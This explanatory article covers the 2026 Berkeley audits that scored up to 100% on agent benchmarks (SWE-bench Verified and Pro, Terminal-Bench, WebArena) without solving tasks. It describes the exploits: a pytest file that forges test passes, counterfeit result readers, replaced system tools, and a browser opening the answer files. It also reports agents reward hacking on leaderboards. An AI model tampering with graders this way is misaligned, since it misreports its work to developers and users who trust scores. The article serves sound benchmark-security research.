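# How UC Berkeley researchers scored full marks on AI agent benchmarks without solving the tasks

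## Agent benchmarks, their harnesses and what the Berkeley team reported

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to complete a task. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, with software that scores the results automatically. Depending on the benchmark, an agent may have to repair a bug in a real program, change a setting on a desktop computer or find a fact on a website. AI companies publish the scores when they release a model. Buntz (2026) writes in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that investors use the scores to justify valuations and engineers use them to decide which model to deploy.

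In April 2026 a team at UC Berkeley reported scoring at or near 100% on most of eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving any of the tasks, by exploiting the software that runs and grades the tests. A month later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported much the same result from an audit of ten benchmarks, five of which were also in the April report. Both publications examine how high an agent can score on these benchmarks without doing any of the work, and neither ranks AI models.

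### One task, from setup to score

SWE-bench Verified is a good example to follow because it is among the most prominent benchmarks and its procedure is simple. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a written report of a problem in a popular Python project. These reports, called issues, are posted on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code.

The harness is the software that sets up a benchmark's tasks, runs the agent and computes the score. For each task, it starts a container, an isolated software environment that behaves much like a separate computer and contains the project's code. The agent receives the text of the issue and starts working on it.

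"Harness" also has a second meaning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the evaluation harness just described from the agent harness, or scaffold. A scaffold is the program that relays a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. Without one, a language model can only produce text. A benchmark score therefore always measures the model and scaffold together.

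The agent works roughly as a programmer would. It reads files, makes changes, runs commands and looks at the results, often over many turns. It then delivers a patch, which is a list of changes to the project's code. The agent's own opinion of the patch does not affect the grade. Anthropic illustrates this with a flight-booking agent, which may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

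The harness's grader then decides whether the agent solved the task. On SWE-bench Verified, it uses tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The harness applies the patch inside a container, restores the official test files in case the agent has altered them, and runs the tests. The agent gets credit only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

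Many tasks have no tests, so the grader compares the agent's work with a gold answer, which is a reference answer or solution. If the question is how many orders a web shop received in March, the gold answer is a number, and a few lines of code can check for it. Free-form answers are harder to check because two correct ones may share almost no words, so some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the agent's answer and decides whether it is right. According to Anthropic, code is cheaper and more reproducible as a grader, but it can wrongly reject a correct answer that takes an unexpected form. LLM judges handle varied answers better, but they can give different verdicts on the same answer and need to be calibrated against human graders. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses both code and LLM judges.

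Finally, the harness adds up the results. With 500 tasks, each is worth 0.2 percentage points. The public sees these total scores. Anthropic, for example, reports that language models went from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified within a year.

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its benchmark score depends on how attempts are counted. If it succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at every task, it will pass about 42% of the tasks three times in a row and about 98% at least once in three tries. Any of these figures could serve as the headline score. To interpret that score, readers also need to know the scaffold, the settings and the version of the harness. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, graded benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much of this information they disclose. Eight papers on agent benchmarks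 averaged 0.38, while four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully identified the container image, the exact software environment in which the evaluation ran. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone and in one pass, so the averages are rough, but anyone can check whether a paper identifies the container image.

Company announcements have the same gap. Marie (2026) complained about it in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* in September, after Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked better at agentic coding than OpenAI's GPT-6 on the published scores, but there was very little information about the harness, prompts or tools behind the comparison.

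### Trust boundaries and reward hacking

Even a fully documented score depends on the agent being unable to tamper with what the grader reads. The trust boundary is the line between what the agent can change and what the grader relies on. SWE-bench Verified does not maintain this boundary, because the tests run in the same container as the agent's patch and the grader accepts the results from that container. A patch can therefore change the reported results without fixing the bug. Wang and colleagues use this flaw as their motivating example.

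Reward hacking is the general term for raising the score without performing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with numerical rewards for good results. NIST's *1. Background*, an introduction to the subject from the US standards agency, notes that developers have long had to design training tasks carefully, because models converge on unintended solutions whenever these earn a high reward. Agents make the problem worse because a model that can write and run code has many more ways to reach a passing grade than one that can only answer questions. The designers of a benchmark will not have thought of them all.

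Under NIST's approach, a model can cheat without knowing that it is breaking the rules. If a solution violates the evaluator's intent, the test may no longer measure what people think it measures. Comparisons between models also become skewed, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions is at a disadvantage against one that does not. This approach suits the Berkeley results especially well, since most of the April exploits involved no working language model and so no model intentions to consider.

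### The April scores

Hao Wang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, led the work, together with Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song. Their report was public by 11 April 2026, when the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) commented on it in *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks*. Hanchen Li joined the five for the paper of 12 May.

The team ran what press accounts call an exploit agent against the eight benchmarks. The name is generous. According to *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked*, a newsletter article that goes through the April report in detail, the program wrote no solutions and in most cases never called a language model at all. The same article gives these scores and task counts:

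| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Number of tasks | Score with no task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in Python projects | 500 | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software engineering jobs | 731 | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical work on the command line | 89 | 100% |
| FieldWorkArena | Questions about images, videos and documents | 890 | 100% |
| CAR-bench | Conversations in which an assistant must follow set policies | Hallucination tasks only | 100% |
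| WebArena | Tasks on websites, in a browser | 812 | About 100% |
| GAIA | Research questions for a general assistant | 165 | About 98% |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 369 | 73% |

Accounts differ on how many of these scores were perfect. The headline of Buntz's article, published in the trade magazine R&D World on 22 April, lists six benchmarks at 100%, but the text lists five at 100% and a sixth at roughly 100%. The sixth must be WebArena, and the difference seems to be due to rounding. A larger qualification applies to CAR-bench, whose 100% covers only its hallucination tasks, while the other scores cover whole benchmarks.

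The last column gives each benchmark's hack rate, which is the share of tasks that the harness marks as solved when an exploit has solved none. A hack rate of 100% does not imply that any company obtained its published score this way, and it does not make honest results worthless. An agent that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified by writing real patches has still made the tests pass for 300 bugs. The problem, according to Wang and colleagues, is that people who use a score have no principled way to tell genuine problem-solving from an exploited weakness in the grader.

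### What counted as an exploit in May

A hack rate proves more or less depending on what the hacker was allowed to do. Anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer could type a perfect score into the results file, and nobody would learn anything from it. Wang and colleagues therefore set rules for BenchJack, their automated tool for finding exploitable flaws in benchmarks.

An exploit must run the benchmark through its official entry point, as an honest user would. It must use the benchmark's default agent setup or a minimal one, with no tricks built into the scaffold. It may rely only on information a model could observe and actions a model could take during the evaluation. It may not change the benchmark beforehand, especially the grader. Wang and colleagues call such changes cheating and reserve the term "reward hacking" for what an agent could do from inside the evaluation.

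Under BenchJack's written instructions, if a benchmark comes with a working scaffold, the exploit keeps the scaffold and replaces the model with a stand-in that returns prepared responses. If there is no working scaffold, the agent may have at most the tools of the example agents in the benchmark's code. It may not use memorised answers, download files or consult its own configuration in order to cheat. If the benchmark does not specify how to run an agent, the exploit may not assume internet access or an answer file that happens to be on the machine. It also may not rely on a mistake by the person running the test. A second pass checks each exploit against these rules and records only the tasks that the exploit actually hacked.

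The stand-in explains how a system with no ability can get full marks, but it also limits what the result can establish. A successful exploit shows that a certain series of actions was available to a model, but not whether a model would find it. Wang and colleagues concede that some of their exploits might be hard for models to create in practice.

The team seems to have interpreted its own rules loosely in at least one case. MLE-bench is a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which the agent must predict hidden labels, but the labels can be recovered from data that Kaggle, which hosted the original competitions, makes public. BenchJack's exploit used this data to succeed on 74 of the 75 competitions. It had to download the data first, which seems to conflict with the team's ban on downloading files. The flaw is still real, because the benchmark's containers have unrestricted network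 access and an agent could download the same data during a run.

The independent coverage does not establish whether the April exploits met the same standard. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked* reports that the exploits it describes went through the official evaluation pipeline, which would satisfy the first of the May rules. But it also reports that, for GAIA, the team's agent had downloaded the published answers in advance and looked them up. The May rules would exclude that, and GAIA is not among the ten benchmarks in the May audit. The 98% on GAIA is therefore good evidence that a dishonest entrant could have placed near the top of the leaderboard, but much weaker evidence about what an agent might do unprompted during a test. The other seven April scores may or may not meet the May rules, so we cannot assume that they carry the same guarantees as the May figures.

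### Exploits are not contamination

People doubted benchmark scores well before 2026, usually because of contamination, which means that a model has seen the answers during training. Researchers have documented contamination on many language-model benchmarks. Buntz rightly treats an agent scoring 100% without solving any tasks as a different failure, though readers may well mistake it for contamination.

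When a contaminated model gives the right answer, the grader is correct to mark it as right, but it is wrong to assume that the model had to work the answer out. In a harness exploit, the fault lies in the grading or in what the agent can reach while it works, so even a model that has never seen the benchmark can use it. Fresh tasks deal with contamination, at least until the new answers leak. They don't fix a harness that lets the agent's patch rewrite the test results, because that flaw works the same way whatever bug the agent is asked to fix.

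In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the body within NIST that evaluates AI models, divide cheating by models into two categories. In grader gaming, a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high mark for work that misses the point of the task. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, for instance by finding a walkthrough on the internet. Their examples of solution contamination involve what the model does during the test, although "contamination" often refers to test solutions in a model's training data.

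A single leaked file can cause both problems. A public code repository contains 5,000 questions from NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks in the May audit, alongside their correct answers. A model that saw this file in training and reproduces it from memory is contaminated in the ordinary sense. An agent that opens the file during a task has committed solution contamination, and Wang and colleagues would blame the benchmark for shipping its answers with the test. Their rules allow exploits of the second kind but forbid the use of memorised answers, so the May hack rates measure weaknesses in the benchmarks separately from anything a model may have learned in training.

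## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: test results the agent could rewrite

### Where the tests come from

SWE-bench takes its tests from the programmers who fixed the bugs. A programmer who wants to change a project on GitHub submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers accept or reject. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests.

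They then split each pull request into changes to the program, which became the gold answer, and changes to the test files, which became the check on an agent's work. The agent sees neither part. The grader scores the agent's patch only by the test results and doesn't compare it line by line with the gold answer, because two good fixes for the same bug can look different.

Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's tests twice, once without the developer's fix and once with it. A fail-to-pass test failed the first time and passed the second, so it detects the bug. A pass-to-pass test passed both times and guards against new damage. The grader ignores all other tests. They dropped pull requests with no fail-to-pass test, which were useless for grading. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function first named in the fix, since nobody could guess the name. This left 2,294 tasks. The median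 task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024. The SWE-bench website describes it as 500 problems that engineers had confirmed to be solvable. "Verified" therefore means that an honest agent has a fair chance at the tasks, not that the harness is secure. Epoch AI, a research group that does its own evaluations, uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own infrastructure, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

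### From the test log to the verdict

As the tests run, the test program prints a log with each test's name and outcome. Another program, which we'll call the results reader, turns this log into a list of test names and outcomes. The grader then looks up the tests it needs in that list.

The rule is easy to write down. Let F be the set of fail-to-pass tests, P the set of pass-to-pass tests and R the set of tests that the results reader lists as passed. The task counts as solved if

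F ∪ P ⊆ R

or in words, if every required test is among the reported passes. A required test that is missing from the log counts as a failure. There is no partial credit either. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which uses the official evaluation service, treats an attempt with a single failed test as unsuccessful, in order to catch subtle breakdowns as well as obvious ones.

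The current harness is slightly more lenient than this. According to its technical documentation, SWE-bench's *Harness API*, a pass-to-pass test that the test program skips does not count as damage, but a skipped fail-to-pass test counts as a failure. Otherwise, according to a comment in the code, a patch that made all the fail-to-pass tests skip would get full credit. The developers had evidently considered that a patch might affect the tests as well as the program.

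All of this makes the grading strict. It is also highly repeatable, because the official service uses fixed copies of each project and a standard environment, so the same patch should get the same verdict every time. But the grader's only information about the agent's code is R, which the agent could change. Running the same patch again doesn't protect against this, because the second log will be as false as the first.

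### The fault in Verified

A test can check code only by running it, so the agent's code and the developers' tests have to run together. In SWE-bench Verified, they run inside the same container that produces the results. The project moved its harness to containers in June 2024, and the SWE-bench documentation presents them as a way to isolate the evaluation of each task. The containers keep tasks from interfering with one another, but they don't protect the tests from the patch being tested.

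The harness restores only the official test files that the developer's test changes had touched. It does not remove other files the agent has added. Removing them all would be hard, because a genuine fix sometimes needs a new file.

Most of the 12 projects run their tests with pytest, a widely used test program for Python. When pytest starts, it loads any settings files it finds in the folders that contain the tests and in the folders above them. These files can also contain code, which, according to pytest's *Writing plugins*, can take part in every stage of a test run, from collecting the tests to reporting the results. Programmers use this code for tasks such as preparing a temporary database before each test. This is ordinarily safe because the people who write the settings want to know whether their code works, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent whose only aim is a high score.

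In the exploit, the agent's patch adds a settings file that pytest loads automatically and that is not on the harness's list of files to restore. This file changes the recorded outcome of each test to a pass. In Wang and colleagues' opening example, it is nine lines long. The bug is still there, and the official test files are intact. The log has the right format and test names, but the outcomes are false. Because the file makes no reference to the bug, the agent can submit the same patch for every task.

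Wang and colleagues also found weaknesses in how the harness reads the log. It looks for results between two plain-text markers, which any program in the container could print. If it finds no results there, it searches the whole log. The harness also skips any task that already has a finished report on the host computer. Wang and colleagues mention that planting such reports would take even less effort, but this would seem to break their own rules, since an agent inside a container could not normally reach the folder where the reports are.

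In the May audit, the exploit passed all 500 tasks, matching the 100% that the team reported in April. Wang and colleagues write in the main text that the settings file passes "almost all" tasks, but in the appendix they report the full 500. The two statements may refer to different versions of the exploit, since the team built the opening example by hand and the appendix covers the exploits that BenchJack produced.

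The mechanism is clear for projects that use pytest, but the published explanation does not account for the full reported total of 500. The web framework Django supplied 850 of the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, and Verified includes Django tasks too. Django runs its tests with its own program, so a pytest settings file should have no effect on them. Yet the appendix describes a single pytest settings file as the patch for every task. The working exploit may also have used one of the weaknesses in the log reading, but the description does not mention it.

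The harness documentation now includes a comment that a patch can print its own passes, for instance from a settings file. To catch this, the harness compares the log with the test program's exit status, a number the program returns when it finishes to indicate whether something went wrong. If the exit status signals a problem but the log contains no failures, the harness rejects the run. This check is sensible, but the exit status comes from the same container as the log, so the agent's code may have been able to influence both.

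### True and reported results on one task

Suppose a task has 3 fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests. These numbers are invented but not unusual for SWE-bench, where the average task has about 9 fail-to-pass tests and about 120 tests in total. The table shows what happens to five patches.

| What the patch does | Fail-to-pass tests that truly pass | Pass-to-pass tests that truly pass | Reported passes | Verdict |
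|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 3 of 3 | 40 of 40 | 43 of 43 | Solved |
| Fixes part of the bug | 2 of 3 | 40 of 40 | 42 of 43 | Not solved |
| Fixes the bug but breaks something else | 3 of 3 | 39 of 40 | 42 of 43 | Not solved |
| Only adds the settings file | 0 of 3 | 40 of 40 | 43 of 43 | Solved |
| Adds the settings file and damages the program | 0 of 3 | 25 of 40 | 43 of 43 | Solved |

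The first three patches don't tamper with the test results, so their reported results are true. The second and third nearly pass but score zero, which shows how strict the rule is when the log is accurate.

The fourth patch corresponds to the Berkeley exploit. It leaves the program unchanged, so the 40 tests that passed before still pass, and only three of the 43 reported passes are false. On a median SWE-bench task, with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, the exploit would have to falsify one result out of 52. Jimenez and colleagues call a genuine attempt with this outcome a "No-Op", because it neither fixes nor breaks anything. It was a common way for models to fail in 2023.

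The fifth patch makes the program worse. As long as the tests still run, the settings file hides the new failures along with the old ones, so the grader gives this patch the same credit as the complete fix in the first row.

Repeating the fourth patch on all 500 tasks produces a score of 100% with no bug fixed, which would at least make people suspicious. But if an agent fixed 300 bugs and added the settings file on 60 of the tasks it would otherwise fail, its score would rise from 60% to 72%, which looks like ordinary progress. Anyone who read those 60 patches would probably notice the strange file, but someone who saw only the score would have no reason to check.

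### What differs in SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder benchmark in the same style in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They note that 161 of the 500 tasks on Verified require changing only one or two lines. The reference solutions on Pro change an average of 107 lines across four files, and the projects include code in JavaScript, TypeScript and Go as well as Python. The best model in their September 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks.

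Deng and colleagues also had people review the tests and remove those that were irrelevant or too broad. They ran the tests several times against the gold answers and removed any that gave inconsistent results. To make it less likely that models had trained on the code, they chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from using them and bought private code from start-ups. These measures make the benchmark harder to pass from memory and less likely to reject a good solution, but they don't stop a patch from interfering with the grading.

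Like Verified, Pro applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in the same container. Pro also runs the program that reads the test results there, so Wang and colleagues could replace it with a version that reports passes whatever happens in the tests. Verified runs this program outside the container, so an exploit has to give it a false log.

Their method depended on the programming language. In the Python projects, they again used a settings file that pytest loads automatically. In the Go projects, they added a test file containing code that runs on start-up. The JavaScript projects did not require a new reader, because the existing one accepted ready-made results from whatever the agent's code printed. A pytest settings file alone would not have been enough, because 465 of Pro's 731 public tasks come from projects outside Python. All three methods exploit the same underlying fault, so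 pytest's automatic loading is only one way to exploit it.

A false results reader still has to report the right test names, since a missing test counts as a failure. The scoring rule requires the names in F and P to appear among the reported passes but allows any others, so the replacement reader collects everything in the project's test files that looks like a test name and marks it as passed. In the example above, it might report 600 passes. If these include the 43 required names, the task counts as solved, even if some of the other 557 are not tests.

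The rule exists because a test run often includes tests unrelated to the task, and it would be unfair to fail an agent because one of them passed. Verified ignores extra passes for the same reason, but the exploit there didn't need them, because it changed the outcomes of real tests and so already had the correct names. Limiting extra passes on Pro would have made the forgery take more work, but it would not have fixed the flaw, because the agent would still control the program that writes the list.

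The exploit passed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro when run through the official evaluation pipeline. The May audit did not include the other 1,134 tasks, which Deng and colleagues keep private. They hold back 858 of these to check for overfitting, and the other 276 come from the start-ups' code. The exploit works without the answers, so if the private tasks run on the same harness, they are probably just as vulnerable.

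### One flaw under several labels

Wang and colleagues sort benchmark flaws into eight classes, and four of them come up in their discussion of SWE-bench. An isolation failure means that the agent and the grader share an environment. Trusting untrusted output means that the grader accepts results that the agent could have altered. Weak string matching means that the grader looks for certain words without checking enough of their context, and an evaluation logic gap is a route to a high score that skips a proper check. The paper does not classify the two benchmarks in the same way throughout:

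| Part of the paper | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of the ten benchmarks | Trusting untrusted output | Isolation failure, trusting untrusted output |
| Examples of each class | Isolation failure | Not used as an example |
| Detailed descriptions of the exploits | Evaluation logic gaps, trusting untrusted output | Isolation failure, weak string matching, trusting untrusted output |

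Each label is defensible. The exploit on Verified works only if the agent's file can reach the test program and the grader accepts the results that program reports. The first condition is an isolation failure and the second is misplaced trust, so choosing between them is a matter of emphasis. The label "evaluation logic gaps" is harder to defend because, although there are real faults in how the harness reads its log, rewriting the test outcomes does not depend on them.

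The classes are therefore best understood as conditions that can occur together in a single exploit, so counting flaws by class is risky. In the overview, Wang and colleagues list four benchmarks under isolation failure and four under trusting untrusted output. If they had listed Verified under isolation failure there, as they do in their examples, the count would be five to three, even though the benchmarks and their hack rates would be the same.

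## Terminal-Bench: agent and grader on the same machine

On SWE-bench the agent submits a patch, while Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line inside a container and grades the state of the container when the agent finishes.

Stanford and the Laude Institute led the first release of Terminal-Bench in May 2025, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard page *Agentic Coding*, which also lists the later versions. It had 80 tasks, including scientific workflows, network configuration, games, data analysis and cybersecurity. Version 2.0 followed in November 2025 with 89 harder tasks, the same number the April report covered. By August 2026 the benchmark had reached version 4.0, with 66 tasks.

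### From the instruction to the verdict

Each task consists of a written instruction, a container with the software and files the agent needs, a gold answer (a script that completes the task), tests and a time limit. *Tasks*, Terminal-Bench's guide for task writers, tells them not to put the tests in the container beforehand. The harness copies the tests in only after the agent stops. A test script then installs the tools it needs, examines the container and reports the outcome.

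As on SWE-bench, an agent solves a task only if every required test passes, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its own version of the benchmark. Each leaderboard result is the average of five runs of the benchmark.

Running the tests where the agent has worked lets them check results that are hard to hand over as files, such as a running web server or a set of changed settings. Harbor, the framework that Terminal-Bench has used since version 2.0, also lets task writers put the grader in a separate container. According to Harbor's documentation, such a grader can check only the files that Harbor copies across, and not, for example, running processes. Sharing a container therefore allows a wider range of tasks, but the grader then depends on a system that the agent has controlled.

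### Why late delivery doesn't protect the tests

Delivering the tests late prevents the agent from reading them for hints or editing them while it works. But the tests depend on other programs to run, and the command shell, the programming language and the tools for downloading software are already in the container when the tests arrive. In most tasks the agent has had administrator rights there, so it could have replaced any of these programs and made the test results unreliable.

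The Berkeley exploit replaces a standard system program that the test script uses during setup, so the script ends up with a fake testing tool that reports success whatever state the container is in. The exploit never alters the official test files, so a check for changes to them would find nothing wrong. Unlike the SWE-bench Verified exploit, which changed the results of real tests, this one works even if the real tests never run.

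hrbrmstr attributes the April score of 100% to replaced system programs, the same approach that Wang and colleagues describe in May. In the May paper's appendix, a single exploit passes 241 of 241 tasks. It needs no knowledge of any particular task, because it attacks the setup that the test scripts have in common.

BenchJack also found faults in individual tasks. Three tasks left the solution script among the files used to build the container, and the graders for two others took text that the agent could influence and ran it as code. Fixing those five tasks would not have affected the main exploit. Removing the agent's administrator rights is also not easy, because many command-line tasks involve installing and configuring software.

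### 89 tasks or 241

The May paper lists 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in its main table but reports results on 241 in its appendix. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Repeated runs of the whole benchmark can't account for it, because 241 is not a multiple of 89.

The most likely explanation is that the exploit ran on an older, larger collection of tasks. ElizaOS, an open-source agent project, keeps a copy of a Terminal-Bench folder called "original-tasks" that contains exactly 241 tasks. Terminal-Bench's official registry also lists a pre-release collection of 247, so the benchmark's developers had many more tasks than they included in version 2.0.

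The appendix offers some support for this explanation. It describes a results reader that takes the verdict from the text on the terminal, a component that the original harness had and Harbor dropped. But the appendix also mentions files specific to how Harbor runs tasks, so it seems to combine two generations of the software. The hack rate is 100% on either count, but we can't be sure that the 241 tasks include all 89 in version 2.0, so the April result is clearer evidence for those 89.

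### When no results count as a pass

Wang and colleagues found a separate fault in how the original harness decided whether a task was solved. The harness marked a task as solved if every test result it collected was a pass. An empty list of results also met this condition, because it contained no failures. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and Python follows the same convention.

SWE-bench avoids this mistake by starting from a list of required tests. The table compares the two rules on an invented task with five tests.

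| What the harness finds in the output | Rule: all reported results are passes | Rule: all five required tests are reported as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes | Solved | Solved |
| Four passes and one failure | Not solved | Not solved |
| One pass, with four tests missing | Solved | Not solved |
| No results | Solved | Not solved |

Rejecting an empty list corrects the last row of the table but not the third, where one passing test still counts as passing all five. To catch that case, the harness needs a list of the tests that should have run.

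The main exploit used a counterfeit tool to supply false passes, so it did not need the harness to give credit for an empty list. Fixing that fault would not stop the harness from accepting forged results, and the fault could remain even in a secure container. Wang and colleagues do not report how many tasks an agent could pass with an empty list alone. Harbor dropped the old results reader, so the fault should not carry over to version 2.0 in the same form.

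### An audit of the tasks

While the Berkeley team was working, another group was looking for tasks that agents failed because the tasks themselves were faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Buchanan, Linderman and Ré reported defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The repaired tasks came out as version 2.1 on 6 May, six days before the Berkeley paper. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account of the defects in November under the same main title.

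Version 2.0's tasks had gone through human review, checks by language models and tests for exploits before its release, but within months its issue trackers contained more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. The auditors combined these reports with records of earlier agent runs and had AI agents propose repairs, which the maintainers reviewed. The auditors also reran each gold answer to see whether it still passed.

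In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. One task required the agent to speed up a database query, and its tests rejected any change to the database file, a restriction missing from the instructions. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page. Eight tasks had problems with their environment, usually too little time, memory or processing power. Some tasks had more than one defect, so these numbers add up to more than 28. The release announcement from Terminal-Bench (2026) counts nine tasks with outside changes, while the November paper counts 12.

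The 28 repairs probably did not fix every defect. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) flagged more tasks in the same benchmark, including seven with suspected major defects that people then reviewed.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Most scores rose. The largest gain was 12.1 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, which also climbed three places. This was well above the usual gain. The line that best fits the results is

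score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

so an agent with 60% on the old version would be expected to get about 64.5% on the new one. The two weakest agents lost ground. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks.

The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the change in an agent's rank and n is the number of agents, then without ties

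ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result was 0.958. For 19 agents, that is what we would get if each moved by about one and a half places in the ranking. No agent moved by more than three. The audit therefore supports broad comparisons made on version 2.0, but a claim that one agent beat its nearest rival could depend on the version.

Time limits also affected the scores. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. With GPT 5.4 mini, OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored about 30 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the usual time, the gap shrank to 5 points, so a large part of it came from a difference in speed.

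### Why defects lower scores and exploits raise them

A grader can make two kinds of mistake, and they push the score in opposite directions:

reported score = tasks truly solved − correct work rejected + failed work accepted

Most of the defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 made the grader reject correct work. One task required a single program that runs as both C and Python. Fixing only its tests raised the average pass rate from 5% to 80%, because the old tests had been rejecting agents' correct solutions.

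A harness exploit makes the grader accept failed work. Suppose an agent solves 60 of the 89 tasks, but the grader wrongly rejects 8 of its solutions. Its reported score is 52 out of 89, or 58%. Repairing the tasks would raise the score to the correct 67%. An exploit like Berkeley's would raise it to 100%, because it passes every task, including the broken ones. Three tasks in version 2.0 defeated every agent in the audit, so a perfect score should have aroused suspicion.

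Task defects can also raise scores. In a task about fixing a document's layout, a faulty build had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, and it gave credit for work that the repaired grader rejects. The task's average pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one, though many of the falls were only a few points and may be due to chance.

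Exploits also affect rankings differently from defective tasks. A defective task usually lowers several agents' scores, so their order can stay the same even when the scores are wrong. An exploit helps only the agent that uses it, and could move that agent from last place to first. The correlation of 0.958 therefore doesn't show that the rankings are safe from reward hacking.

Wrongly rejected work is also easier to discover, because people have good reason to complain when their agents fail unfairly but little reason to report a pass they did not deserve. Rerunning the gold answer can reveal that a task rejects correct work, but not that it accepts a counterfeit, since the gold answer passes either way. To find false passes, someone usually has to look at what the agent did. Terminal-Bench began to require a record of the agent's actions for every passing attempt after its community found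 several cases of cheating and reward hacking on the 2.0 leaderboard. Most of the reward hacking came from agents that had found solutions on the internet.

The announcement of version 2.1 mentions no change to where the tests run, so the Berkeley exploit probably still worked. BenchJack's patches also kept the shared container, and 228 of the 241 tasks remained hackable. For version 3.0, released in July 2026, Terminal-Bench moved the grader to a separate container and now copies over only the files the agent produced. According to the developers, this prevents many forms of reward hacking. It also lets them regrade old attempts after correcting a test. Since version 4.0, a change in the second part of the version number has meant that old attempts need regrading, for example because Terminal-Bench has closed a loophole in a grader.

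## WebArena: an answer key the browser could open

The Berkeley team found that an agent on WebArena could use its web browser to open the files containing the answers. The agent has no command line, so it can't replace system programs as the exploit on Terminal-Bench did.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of four common kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-sharing site GitLab and the back office of an online store. It also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad and reference works such as Wikipedia. Researchers host these themselves in containers and can reset them to the same starting state, so changes on the live internet don't affect the results.

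The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which the benchmark's designers filled in with different names, products or places. Depending on the task, the agent must report a piece of information, find a page, or change something, for example by posting a message or deleting a review. In 2023 the best agent, based on GPT-4, solved 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample.

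### Four ways to grade a web task

When a task asks for information, the grader usually compares the text of the agent's answer with the gold answer. Zhou and colleagues defined a strict check, which requires the two to be identical, and a loose one, which only requires the gold answer to appear somewhere in the agent's answer. For example, one task gives a phone number and asks for the customer's name and email address. The loose check passes any answer that contains both, however the agent words it.

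If the task is to find a page, the grader can compare the browser's final address with the correct one. If the task is to change something, it can inspect the content of the page that should have changed. For example, one task is to post a question about whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The grader finds the newest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the words "a car in NYC".

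These checks can't reliably grade some answers. For example, an agent comparing the walking and driving times between two places can write "2h58min" in several ways, and an answer that swaps the two times still contains all the right words. WebArena gives such answers to an LLM judge, originally GPT-4.

The judge also grades impossible tasks, such as finding a contact number that the shop's website does not provide. For these tasks, the gold answer is "N/A", and the agent should reply that the task can't be done. The success rates in Zhou and colleagues' paper imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible.

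When a task combines several checks, the agent must pass all of them, according to *Secure-CUA* (2026), which uses WebArena to test a defence for computer-using agents.

### The exposed answers

WebArena stores each task in a file with the instruction and whatever the grader needs, such as the gold answer, the correct address or the content that should appear on a page. The agent needs only the instruction, but its browser ran on the machine that held the complete files.

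The agent can visit any address it chooses. WebArena did not prevent it from using the browser to open files on the browser's own computer. In Wang and colleagues' exploit, the stand-in model begins each task by opening the task's file in the browser. The scaffold returns the file's text, including the gold answer, to the model as it would with any web page.

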